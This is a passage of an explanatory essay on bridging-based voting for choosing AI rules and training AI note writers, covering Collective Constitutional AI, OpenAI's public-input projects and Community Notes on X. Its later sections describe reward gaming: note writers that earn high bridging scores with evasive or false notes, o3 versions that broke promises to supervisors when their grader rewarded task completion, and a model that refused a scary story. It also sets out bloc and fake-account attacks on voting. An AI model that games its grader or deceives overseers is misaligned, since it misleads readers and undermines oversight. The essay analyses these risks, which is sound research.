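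Voters can't realistically pick their least favourite from 10,000 statements. They could compare two statements at a time instead, but the procedure would then need about 52 million comparisons. AI models would have to predict most of the answers, so the guarantee would cover the predicted preferences rather than the real ones.

In practice, much smaller samples may be enough. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters and write 100 statements on each of six political topics. They applied several voting rules to a random 20 voters and 20 statements. For each winner, they calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition of the full 100 voters could block it, so lower is better. On abortion, a veto method averaged 0.0008, the Schulze rule 0.0108, and choosing the statement that the most voters ranked first 0.0865. The methods ranked in the same order in data from real elections.

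The Schulze rule did fairly well, since ignoring roughly 1% of the voters in each coalition would have removed every veto. The main argument for the proportional veto is therefore the protection it offers in unusual groups.

A language model that wrote its own compromise did much worse when the group was unusual. When all the voters were conservative and the model was told nothing about them, its compromises on abortion averaged 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.18 for a statement chosen at random. Describing the voters to the model reduced its average to 0.11, still far above the veto method's 0.0013.

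### Strategic voting

Neither *The Structure of Bridging* nor *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* presents a result on strategic voting in its main text. Their guarantees assume that votes reflect what people think.

Voters can gain by vetoing a statement other than the one they like least. Suppose three statements are left and two voters have one veto each. The first prefers A to B to C, and the second prefers B to A to C. If both are honest, the first removes C, the second removes A, and B wins. But if the first removes B instead, the second will remove C, and A wins. Choosing voters at random makes this harder to plan, because the first voter doesn't know who will come next.

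Fake (Sybil) accounts are a more direct threat, since veto power depends on a coalition's share of the voters. If 30 of 100 voters form a minority and an attacker adds 50 fake accounts, the minority's share falls from 30% to 20%. The minority can then block a statement only if it prefers more than 80% of the alternatives, up from 70%. The attacker, with a third of the accounts, can block any statement that those accounts rank below more than two thirds of the alternatives.

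An attacker could also change the set of alternatives. Suppose the minority of 30% prefers eight of ten statements to two hostile ones, and can therefore block both. If participants write the statements, the minority's opponents could submit ten rewordings of the hostile ones. The eight acceptable statements would then make up only 40% of the total, and the minority could no longer block all the hostile ones. Drawing the statements from a fixed AI model would prevent this flooding, but whoever chose the model and its instructions would then influence what each group could block.

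## Has bridging been used to choose rules for an AI?

Bridging has been used to choose rules for an AI several times, but almost always in experiments. The best-documented case is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to influence AI. The two organisations asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then selected the rules by Polis's group-aware consensus.

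It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles called a constitution. The model first learns from answers that an AI has revised to fit the principles. A grader model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices are used to train the model to give answers of that kind. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its Claude models.

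### How the public's rules were collected

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 US adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region but excluded people who took little interest in AI. To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted spam and off-topic answers. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but it required more than having heard of it.

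The team started the conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, to show participants what a suitable rule looked like. Participants could add their own statement after voting on 30 statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP then moderated the statements and kept 275, about a quarter of them. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly written or technically infeasible. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Many of the removals must have been harmless duplicates, but moderation still cut far more statements than the bridging rule did afterwards.

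### What bridging let in and kept out

Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. Their total of 1,094 exceeds the 1,002 participants, probably because the team counted the groups before removing invalid participants and comments. With two groups, a statement's score is roughly the product of the groups' approval rates.

The team had to choose a minimum score for accepting the public's statements. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and accepted the highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Matching the old document was the cautious choice because nobody knew whether training would work with a much longer or shorter one.

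These invented statements show what that meant in groups of 708 and 386.

| Statement | Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Overall approval | Score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| K | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| L | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | No |

K is more popular than J but fails because the smaller group likes it less. L fails because the list is full, even though the groups agree about it completely. Many statements must have failed for the same reason as L, since the median score among the 275 statements was 0.70, and a statement can score that high only if at least 70% of each group approves of it.

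The groups disagreed over how to weigh the individual against the collective. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues list both as failing for lack of consensus between the groups. Other statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group liked them.

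The results for the seed statements give a better idea of what the method filters out. The team had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Seven of those eight have no close match among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. Besides the two about the individual and the collective, they concerned marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. At least nine of the other 13 seeds got in. The paper gives no vote shares for the missing seven, but some may have had majority support, since a statement could have 80% approval and still miss the cut-off.

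Still, a plain vote count would probably have picked many of the same rules as bridging did, because people mostly agreed. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two methods.

### From statements to a trained model

The researchers had to rewrite the accepted statements before using them in training. They merged statements that made the same point, so three about racism and sexism became one. Anthropic was unsure about this step because keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion. The researchers then turned each statement into an instruction to the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

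The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The Public model used the new constitution, and the Standard model used Anthropic's own.

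| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

A 22-point Elo lead means that raters would prefer the Standard model in about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

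The clearest improvement was in social bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the Public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. The two models differed little in political leaning. Anthropic reports that both gave answers to opinion surveys that were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. A constitution that both opinion groups accept doesn't necessarily produce a model whose answers fall midway between political camps.

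Some of the differences in behaviour are easy to trace to particular principles. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model gave evidence that it was real, while the Standard model took no position. But the Public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as getting smarter with more data, while the Standard model correctly said that it didn't learn from new experiences. The public had approved a principle about learning from mistakes, which is a reasonable value but doesn't accurately describe how that model works.

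The experiment showed that a working model can be trained on a bridged constitution. It can't show whether bridging made the model better, because the only other model was trained on a constitution written by a company. Testing the effect of bridging would require a third model, trained on the rules that a simple majority preferred. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

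Neither model replaced Claude. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) states that the Claude model then in production used the company's own constitution. One idea from the experiment did reach a deployed model, Claude 3, whose March 2024 model card credits this research as the source of an added principle on respect for disability rights. Anthropic chose to add it, as the process did not oblige the company to adopt any of the 75.

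### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs projects

Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed the results and interviewed members of some of the teams. They found that nearly all the projects were variations on Polis, probably because OpenAI used a Polis-like system as the example in its call for proposals and asked for methods that could handle at least 500 people.

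Two of the teams used bridging most directly. The one from Remesh, a company that makes software for large group discussions, ran "collective dialogues" in which people wrote answers to a question, voted on other people's answers and chose between pairs of them. The team's report, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describes using bridging-based ranking to find points of consensus, which a language model then turned into draft policy. The other team, Aligned, had people evaluate guidelines for an AI by what Moats and Ganguly call a "community notes" approach, though they don't give its formula.

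Members of the Recursive Public project, run by vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House, worried instead that emphasising consensus would hide the variety of people's opinions. They used language models to group statements by theme and displayed all the statements on a map, without choosing among them. The vTaiwan members said they treat such results as a starting point for in-person negotiation, much as in the Uber consultation.

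Other teams avoided a single list of winners. Generative Social Choice condensed people's opinions into a slate of statements that can include more than one view. The Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot ask people why they held their opinions, hoping to find values that people with different politics share. A University of Washington team, Case Law for AI Policy, asked people to choose between answers to specific situations, such as a guest who won't leave an apartment.

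OpenAI did not have to act on any of these results, and it described the programme as a pilot. Many of the teams told Moats and Ganguly that the company didn't seem very interested in their results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. OpenAI did invite some of the teams to collaborate further. Marci Harris, of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, argued that a process with nothing at stake is only "market research".

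*Chain of Alignment* (2024), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, again used collective dialogues and bridging-based ranking, but the public chose only broad objectives and experts wrote the detailed rules for achieving them. The paper tested this approach on questions about mental health. It presented a way to measure whether a model's answers served the public's objectives, but did not change a deployed model.

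### Public input at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's next large exercise did affect the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its deployed models should behave, but it didn't use a bridging rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

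OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by following the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. The automated system kept the proposals that made the model's rankings match the crowd's more often.

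An average like this can hide a dissatisfied minority. If three-quarters of people agreed with the rankings 90% of the time and the rest only 50% of the time, the average would still be 80%. A bridging rule would have used the lower figure. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements within the crowd matter but left them for future research.

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and practical constraints. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The public therefore influenced the Spec only where the company agreed. There are some good reasons for this, since people judging one answer at a time may not consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone run a mass propaganda campaign.

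Meta has also consulted the public about AI chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* reports on a forum of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum used Deliberative Polling, which records participants' opinions before and after they discuss a subject. The method measures how informed discussion changes people's views, but it doesn't select rules by their support across camps.

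### Community Models

CIP's later *Community Models* describes its own web tool, which lets any group write a constitution through Polis and again uses group-aware consensus to select the principles. Without any change to the underlying model, the AI drafts an answer to each question, checks it against the constitution and revises it before replying.

Three of the communities that tried it were journalists in Sri Lanka, digital influencers in Nigeria and the Second Life Project, which brings together people returning to society after long prison sentences. All three produced a constitution and a working chatbot, so they did use bridging to choose rules for an AI, but they didn't use the chatbots much. CIP concluded that someone with a personal chatbot can usually get what they want by asking for it, and that collective rules would be more useful in systems that individuals can't control,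 such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutors.

### Where the leading developers stand in late 2026

No leading developer is known to choose its published constitution or specification by a bridging rule, though the evidence is much better for Anthropic and OpenAI than for their competitors. Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It lists named authors, including several Claude models, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers for feedback, with no sign that a public vote selected its contents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the company's public feedback mechanisms, alongside what it learns from deploying its models.

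Critics have focused on who has the final say. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, argues that Claude's constitution explicitly gives Anthropic the final say, and that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. Writers in Lawfare also think Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council. These are arguments for giving the public more power. Bridging could help with that but can't do it alone.

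### The case for bridging

A widely used AI serves people from every camp, and they can't each have their own default rules. Bridging offers some assurance that none of them will find the shared rules intolerable. In the 2023 experiment, a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group accepted it. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes people less likely to reject the constitution for ignoring their views.

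A second argument concerns legitimacy. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for finding principles that people widely regard as fair, without first establishing which moral theory is true. People may accept a rule they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. If a developer also commits to a published formula in advance, outsiders with the voting data can check whether a popular rule is missing because a group objected or because the company did. Anthropic and CIP published their anonymised data and code, which makes much of that check possible.

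Both arguments rest on the assumption that the participants' opinion groups correspond to the camps that matter among the people affected. That is doubtful for a sample of Americans who follow AI news, since the model may have users all over the world.

### Bland rules

The most obvious objection is that people who disagree may agree mainly on platitudes. The 75 principles include choosing the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most acceptable" or is "more convenient". Probably no one would oppose these, but they seem to give a model little guidance. Moats and Ganguly make the same point about the shared values that some of OpenAI's grantees were looking for. Republicans and Democrats may both believe in the wisdom of elders, for example, but that belief doesn't help a chatbot with everyday tasks.

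Bridging is only partly to blame. Both experiments asked mostly for general principles, and CIP found in its later project that people tend to come up with abstract values before concrete needs. The communities in that project still produced some very specific rules. The Second Life Project wanted its chatbot to always recommend seeking legal counsel before contacting a parole officer, because what someone tells a parole officer can be used against them. Members of a small community share experiences that make a rule like this obvious, while a national sample might have thought it irrelevant or irresponsible. Asking people about specific cases, as the University of Washington team did, might also help. Fewer rules would pass, because specific cases would expose disagreements that general principles conceal, but the rules that did pass would be more meaningful.

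### Minority claims

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises Collective Constitutional AI for failing to balance democracy with minority rights. It calls the process majoritarian and notes that the constitution left out the values of the smaller opinion group. "Majoritarian" is not quite right, because a majority could not pass a rule that the smaller group rejected. The selection method left out the distinctive values of both groups.

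The criticism is stronger when it concerns protecting minorities, because constitutional rights often protect a minority from something the majority wants to do. Under bridging, a minority that forms its own opinion group can block a harmful rule, but it can't secure a protective one unless the other groups agree. The accessibility principle passed because people without disabilities supported it too. The seed statement about marginalised communities has no equivalent in the final constitution.

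In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to keep such claims. They would label each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the main text and at least one minority version with the same standing, along with who proposed it and why. A disagreement would qualify only if it survived informed discussion, belonged to a recognisable part of the population and concerned values rather than facts. The record would show if the same people kept ending up in the minority.

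This improves on discarding the losing statements, but it postpones the hardest decision. A model still has to answer questions about free speech, and Beltoft and colleagues leave the choice of version to training and deployment, where the model could present several views, use the main version by default or refer the matter to a person. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) instead derives principles from people's general values and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. In its tests, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred without those reasons. Including them might preserve more of what people care about, but it doesn't settle what to do when the reasons conflict.

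### The developer's discretion

A bridging rule covers only one step in a long process. In the 2023 experiment, the organisers also chose the participants, wrote the seed statements, removed three-quarters of the submissions, set the cut-off, merged and reworded what was left, and decided how to train the model. Some of these choices had large effects. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving its data on harmlessness less weight, which a vote on principles would not have done.

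Developers also decide whatever the constitution leaves open, and bridging leaves open the questions on which people disagree most. If Community Notes raters can't agree on a note, the post appears without one, but a model still gives an answer when its constitution has no rule about a contested subject. That answer depends on the model's other principles, its training data and its developer's preferences. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left trade-offs between them to the model. A company could therefore adopt every rule that the public agreed on and still control most of the decisions that people were arguing about.

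## Can an AI be trained on bridging scores without learning to game them?

A constitution chosen by bridging still leaves much of a model's behaviour to its training. A more direct method is to train the model on ratings of what it writes, and reward text that people from opposing camps approve of. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for models that write Community Notes. Three of its authors worked on Community Notes at X.

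They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. In the standard method, a small group of people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLCF would replace those people's preferences with agreement between camps:

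1. A language model drafts a note for a misleading post.
2. A reward model, trained on past Community Notes ratings, predicts how raters with different positions would each rate the draft.
3. The Community Notes formula combines the predicted ratings into an expected bridging score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer so that it produces high-scoring notes more often.
5. The writer proposes notes on X, contributors rate them, and the new ratings improve the reward model.

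People still decide which notes appear. But they can't rate every draft a model writes during training, so the model learns from predicted ratings, including any mistakes in them.

### Supernotes

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had already used bridging scores to choose among AI-written notes, though not to train the AI that wrote them. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes by combining notes that contributors had proposed but X had not displayed. A neural network trained on past ratings then predicted how a randomly chosen jury of real contributors would rate each candidate. The system calculated a bridging score from these predictions, threw out candidates that were argumentative or speculative or that contained new links, and picked the one with the highest score from the rest.

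The network estimated the chance that each juror would give each possible rating, based on the text of the post and the note and the juror's position and leniency. The system then drew a rating at random according to those chances. Always taking the most likely rating would have inflated the scores, because a jury whose members each had a 60% chance of choosing "Helpful" would have become unanimous. Random draws reduced the average error in the bridging score from 0.16 to 0.09.

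In the main experiment, 42 people in the US, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a smaller follow-up, people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so selecting for predicted agreement helped beyond having a language model write the note.

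The predictions may have been too optimistic. Every Supernote in the experiment had a predicted score above 0.40, but the average score from participants' ratings was 0.32. Only about five people rated each note, so the penalty for having few ratings probably explains some of the gap.

Selection could explain some of it too, because the candidate with the highest predicted score is often one that the network overrates. Suppose all 100 candidates had a true score of 0.30, and the network's errors were independent and averaged 0.09. The winner would have a predicted score of about 0.58, 0.28 of it error. The real effect should be smaller, since candidates for the same post share much of their content. But reinforcement learning tries far more than 100 drafts, so it has many more chances to find text that the reward model overrates.

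### AI writers on the live platform

According to Laprevotte, X began letting outside developers run AI note writers in July 2025. People still do all the rating. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September, and soon afterwards an analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes that became visible each day. By May 2026, Indicator found, eight AI contributors wrote about half.

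*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the best independent field test. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker's AI writer published 1,614 notes on posts that users had flagged. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts.

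X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). Under the core model's penalty, a note with a mean residual of 0.55 scores 0.39 with 22 ratings and 0.47 with 51, so timing alone can determine whether X displays it.

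Individual ratings favoured the AI. The table shows the average ratings that Li and Bakker's statistical model implies, on a scale from 0 ("Not Helpful") to 1 ("Helpful").

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The AI notes did at least as well as the human notes in every group, but nearly all their advantage came from neutral and left-leaning raters. Left- and right-leaning raters therefore disagreed more about the AI notes than about the human ones. The AI notes could still earn higher bridging scores because the score estimates how a neutral rater would respond. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

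Later figures for notes in general are more favourable to AI. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found that, among notes written between February and May 2026, 14.1% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human ones. AI and human writers may have chosen different posts, though, so this is not a direct comparison of their skill.

### X's own writer

X now runs the largest AI writer itself, the Community Writer, described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X displayed. It operates through several accounts, and DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the six AI writers dominating Community Notes all belonged to X.

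The Community Writer is the closest thing to RLCF in regular use. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, got extra training on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. Miller and colleagues give few details, so it is unclear whether CN Grok's reward is a predicted bridging score, the reward Li and colleagues proposed.

Raters' approval also guides the rest of the system:

- One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and the writer skips many of the others.
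- Each writing model drafts up to three notes, and another model picks the one that raters are most likely to approve of.
- Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
- After a note has received at least three ratings, the system may delete it if it looks likely to fail.

This makes good use of contributors' time, since the Community Writer's notes made up more than half of the notes displayed but received only 22% of all ratings. But every stage except some checks on sources favours notes that raters will like.

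Other published work on training models with cross-camp approval seems scarce. The name RLCF doesn't reliably identify such work, since *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on scientific citations, which rewards popularity and does not require agreement between camps. The Habermas Machine is related, but it uses a different voting rule.

### How a writer could score well without being accurate

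Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but may be wrong. They also expected a naive version of RLCF to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

Suppose a post claims that a city threw away 5,000 ballots and shows a bin full of envelopes. The envelopes were empty because officials had already counted the ballots. One hundred people rate each of three possible notes. Half belong to a camp that doubts the claim, at position −0.5, and half to a camp that believes it, at 0.5. The approval rates are invented.

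| Note | Approval among doubters | Approval among believers | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is false. The envelopes are empty, and officials counted the ballots." | 95% | 25% | 0.24 |
| "Cities often keep envelopes after an election. Officials will certify the results on Friday." | 80% | 80% | 0.42 |
| "This photo is from a different city in 2016." (untrue) | 85% | 85% | 0.47 |

The score ranks the notes in the wrong order. The direct correction fails, the evasive note passes without stating whether the claim is true, and the false note does best because both camps find it plausible. A human writer could produce any of the three, but a model trained on the score would learn to write whichever kind most often gets the highest score.

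This kind of gaming doesn't need fake accounts, so most of X's defences against manipulation would miss it. Phone checks and clique detection target dishonest raters, but everyone in the example rates honestly. Population-sampled ratings wouldn't help either, because randomly chosen contributors would probably like the same notes.

An AI writer can also raise its hit rate by avoiding difficult subjects. X sets each AI writer's daily quota mainly by this rate, which is the share of its notes that become "Helpful" minus the share that become "Not Helpful". A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A writer whose hit rate matched the 27.2% publication rate that Andreou and Sirivianos found for scams could submit up to 500 notes a day, while one that matched the 6.7% rate they found for immigration could submit only 26. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid contested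 subjects even if they never train a model on bridging scores.

If AI writers learned to produce mostly notes that both camps liked, the bridging algorithm could become less reliable. New contributors would have fewer divisive notes to rate, so more of these contributors would look neutral.

### What has been tested

No published study seems to have tested whether training on bridging scores makes notes less accurate. Existing studies mostly measure approval. De and colleagues asked participants about sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone, but not whether each note was true. Miller and colleagues judge the Community Writer mainly by how many of its notes become "Helpful", and report no independent check of accuracy. The medical review of vaccine notes dates from 2024, before X allowed AI writers.

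The tags in Li and Bakker's study give a partial answer. People who rated a note helpful or somewhat helpful were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for their sources (58.2% vs. 51.2%) and unbiased language (48.3% vs. 45.5%). Critical raters were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased, but about as likely to call them incorrect (24.0% vs. 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance).

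The AI's advantage in those ratings may therefore have come more from tone and sourcing than from accuracy. This is only weak evidence of gaming. AI notes received fewer critical ratings overall, so fewer people may have thought they were incorrect, and raters can miss errors. Li and Bakker also didn't train their writer on bridging scores, though they filtered its notes with a model that predicts raters' approval.

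X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, provide some evidence about what raises a score. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 285 revisions in which Grok adopted at least one suggestion. Revisions that incorporated a challenge to the note's main claim gained an extra 0.085 in bridging score, and those that incorporated an edit to wording or format gained an extra 0.081. Adding context or responding to criticism of sources had no clear effect.

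The estimates are imprecise, and some of the gains may reflect a change of raters, because many contributors rated only one version of a note. Still, a writer trained on the score could learn from data like these that improving a note's presentation raises its score about as much as correcting a claim does.

### Evidence that models learn to please a grader

Research on other tasks gives more reason to worry. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model follows what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its output, when this conflicts with what its developers want. The paper studies versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning.

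They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

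| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied by test. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to what its grader rewards. They don't show how often a note writer would do so, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and the tasks were quite different from writing notes.

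A note writer could also become evasive just because training reinforced phrases that scored well, without learning anything about its raters. A writer that does track what raters reward would be harder to catch. It would write accurate notes where raters could spot a mistake and might write inaccurate ones elsewhere, so its approval ratings would look the same as an honest writer's.

Højmark and colleagues' method could help tell them apart. Researchers could train one copy of a note writer on documents claiming that raters reward accuracy above all, and another on documents claiming they reward an agreeable tone. If the second copy's notes became less accurate, the writer would be putting its raters' approval ahead of accuracy.

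### Possible safeguards

Li and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for trying new styles and approaches as well as for its predicted score. This might prevent blandness, but an original note can still be wrong. They also propose showing raters a debate between two AI models, one attacking a note and the other defending it. That could expose the false claim about the 2016 photo. It would help the direct correction less if believers in the ballot story rejected the evidence however clearly a model presented it.

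X already has one check that doesn't depend on approval. If a note claims that someone has taken an image out of context, the Community Writer compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, and rejects the note unless the source contains the same image. This check, too, should catch the false note about the photo, but it wouldn't catch the evasive one, which contains no false statement.

A fuller solution would include accuracy in the reward, but then someone would have to decide what is accurate, which bridging was meant to avoid. Experts could instead audit a sample of notes without any power over which ones appear. The Community Writer is well suited to this because, on a random 10% of posts, X allows it to submit a note from the standard Grok 4.20 model alongside the one from CN Grok. Fact-checkers could judge both notes without knowing which model wrote them. If CN Grok's notes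 won more approval but were less accurate or omitted more, its extra training would be the most likely cause. The comparison might still understate the problem, because both models' notes must first pass filters that favour what raters like.

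## Would the resistance carry over to choosing an AI's rules?

Only some of the resistance would carry over. Extra support from one camp adds little to a bridging score, whether people are judging notes or rules, so a large camp still couldn't get a principle adopted by turnout alone. But Community Notes also relies on long rating histories and on honest ratings that keep arriving after a note appears, and a public consultation on an AI's rules usually has neither.

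### How choosing rules differs from choosing notes

The table compares Community Notes with a Polis consultation like Collective Constitutional AI.

| Feature | Notes on X | Rules for an AI | Manipulating the rules is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting history | Accounts at least six months old, with past ratings | Newcomers with about 34 votes each | Easier |
| Decisions | Thousands of notes a month | One list of rules | More rewarding, but harder to practise |
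| Corrections | New ratings can remove a note for two weeks | Voting closes before anyone uses the model | Easier |
| Data | Public after 48 hours | Public after the decision, if at all | Harder to plan, but also harder to catch in time |
| What people judge | Raters can go straight to a note | Software picks the next statement | Harder |
| Wording | Contributors write the notes | Organisers supply examples, moderate and reword | Harder for participants, easier for organisers |
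| Final decision | The algorithm | The developer | Harder for participants, easier for the developer |

Selvam and colleagues gave each fake account 100 past ratings to place it in a camp. Polis assigns people to groups after only seven votes, which an attacker's accounts could cast minutes before voting on the principle the attacker is targeting. X's checks for correlated raters would also be less useful in a consultation, because a bloc only has to act together once.

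A false note misleads the readers of one post until other contributors vote it down. A bad rule could affect millions of conversations, so an attacker has reason to spend more on it. Developers can correct their rules, and OpenAI says its Model Spec has changed substantially since 2024. But someone has to notice the problem first, which is hard when the problem is a good rule that a bloc kept out. The attacker's main disadvantage is that they can't practise, whereas on X they could test their accounts on unimportant notes first.

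Organisers who control the wording can make it nearly impossible for participants to manipulate the result, but this gives the organisers more influence. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants rated six criteria for a good answer and could add their own. OpenAI didn't show those additions to anyone else, so no participant could campaign for one. OpenAI also chose the prompts and acknowledges that this choice shaped the feedback.

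### An illustration with 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a Polis consultation in which a principle needs a score of 0.723. That cut-off comes from the 2023 experiment, and the rest of the example is invented. 950 participants vote honestly, 600 in a larger opinion group and 350 in a smaller one. The other 50, or 5%, vote as instructed. Each honest participant votes on a fifth of the statements, so each statement gets 120 honest votes from the larger group and 70 from the smaller.

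In one version, the 50 try to promote principle X, which has 90% approval in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. In the other, they try to block principle Y, which has 90% approval in both. They vote like the smaller group on everything else, so Polis places them in it, except in the last row of the table.

| What the 50 do | Score of X, if they all agree with it | Score of Y, if they all disagree with it |
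|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Vote on a fifth of the statements, like everyone else | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Keep voting until they have seen every statement | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Vote on a fifth, but form a third group | 0.57 | 0.07 |

If the 50 vote as much as everyone else, they can block Y but can't get X adopted. Blocking is easier because nearly everyone already agrees with Y, so each vote against Y lowers its approval rate more than each vote for X raises X's. They also don't need to disguise themselves to block Y, since forming their own group gives them a veto.

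They can get X adopted by voting on every statement. They are still only 5% of participants, but they now cast 50 of the 240 votes on X, or 21%. This would have been a bigger problem in the 2023 experiment, where the average participant voted on only about an eighth of the statements. Showing statements in random order makes a bloc work harder, but doesn't protect a consultation from a bloc that is more patient than everyone else.

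The cut-off is also less fixed than the example suggests. Huang and colleagues were filling a list of fixed length, so blocking one principle would have made room for the next. A bloc could therefore vote down rival principles to promote one that would otherwise have narrowly missed the list.

### Open voting and AI leaderboards

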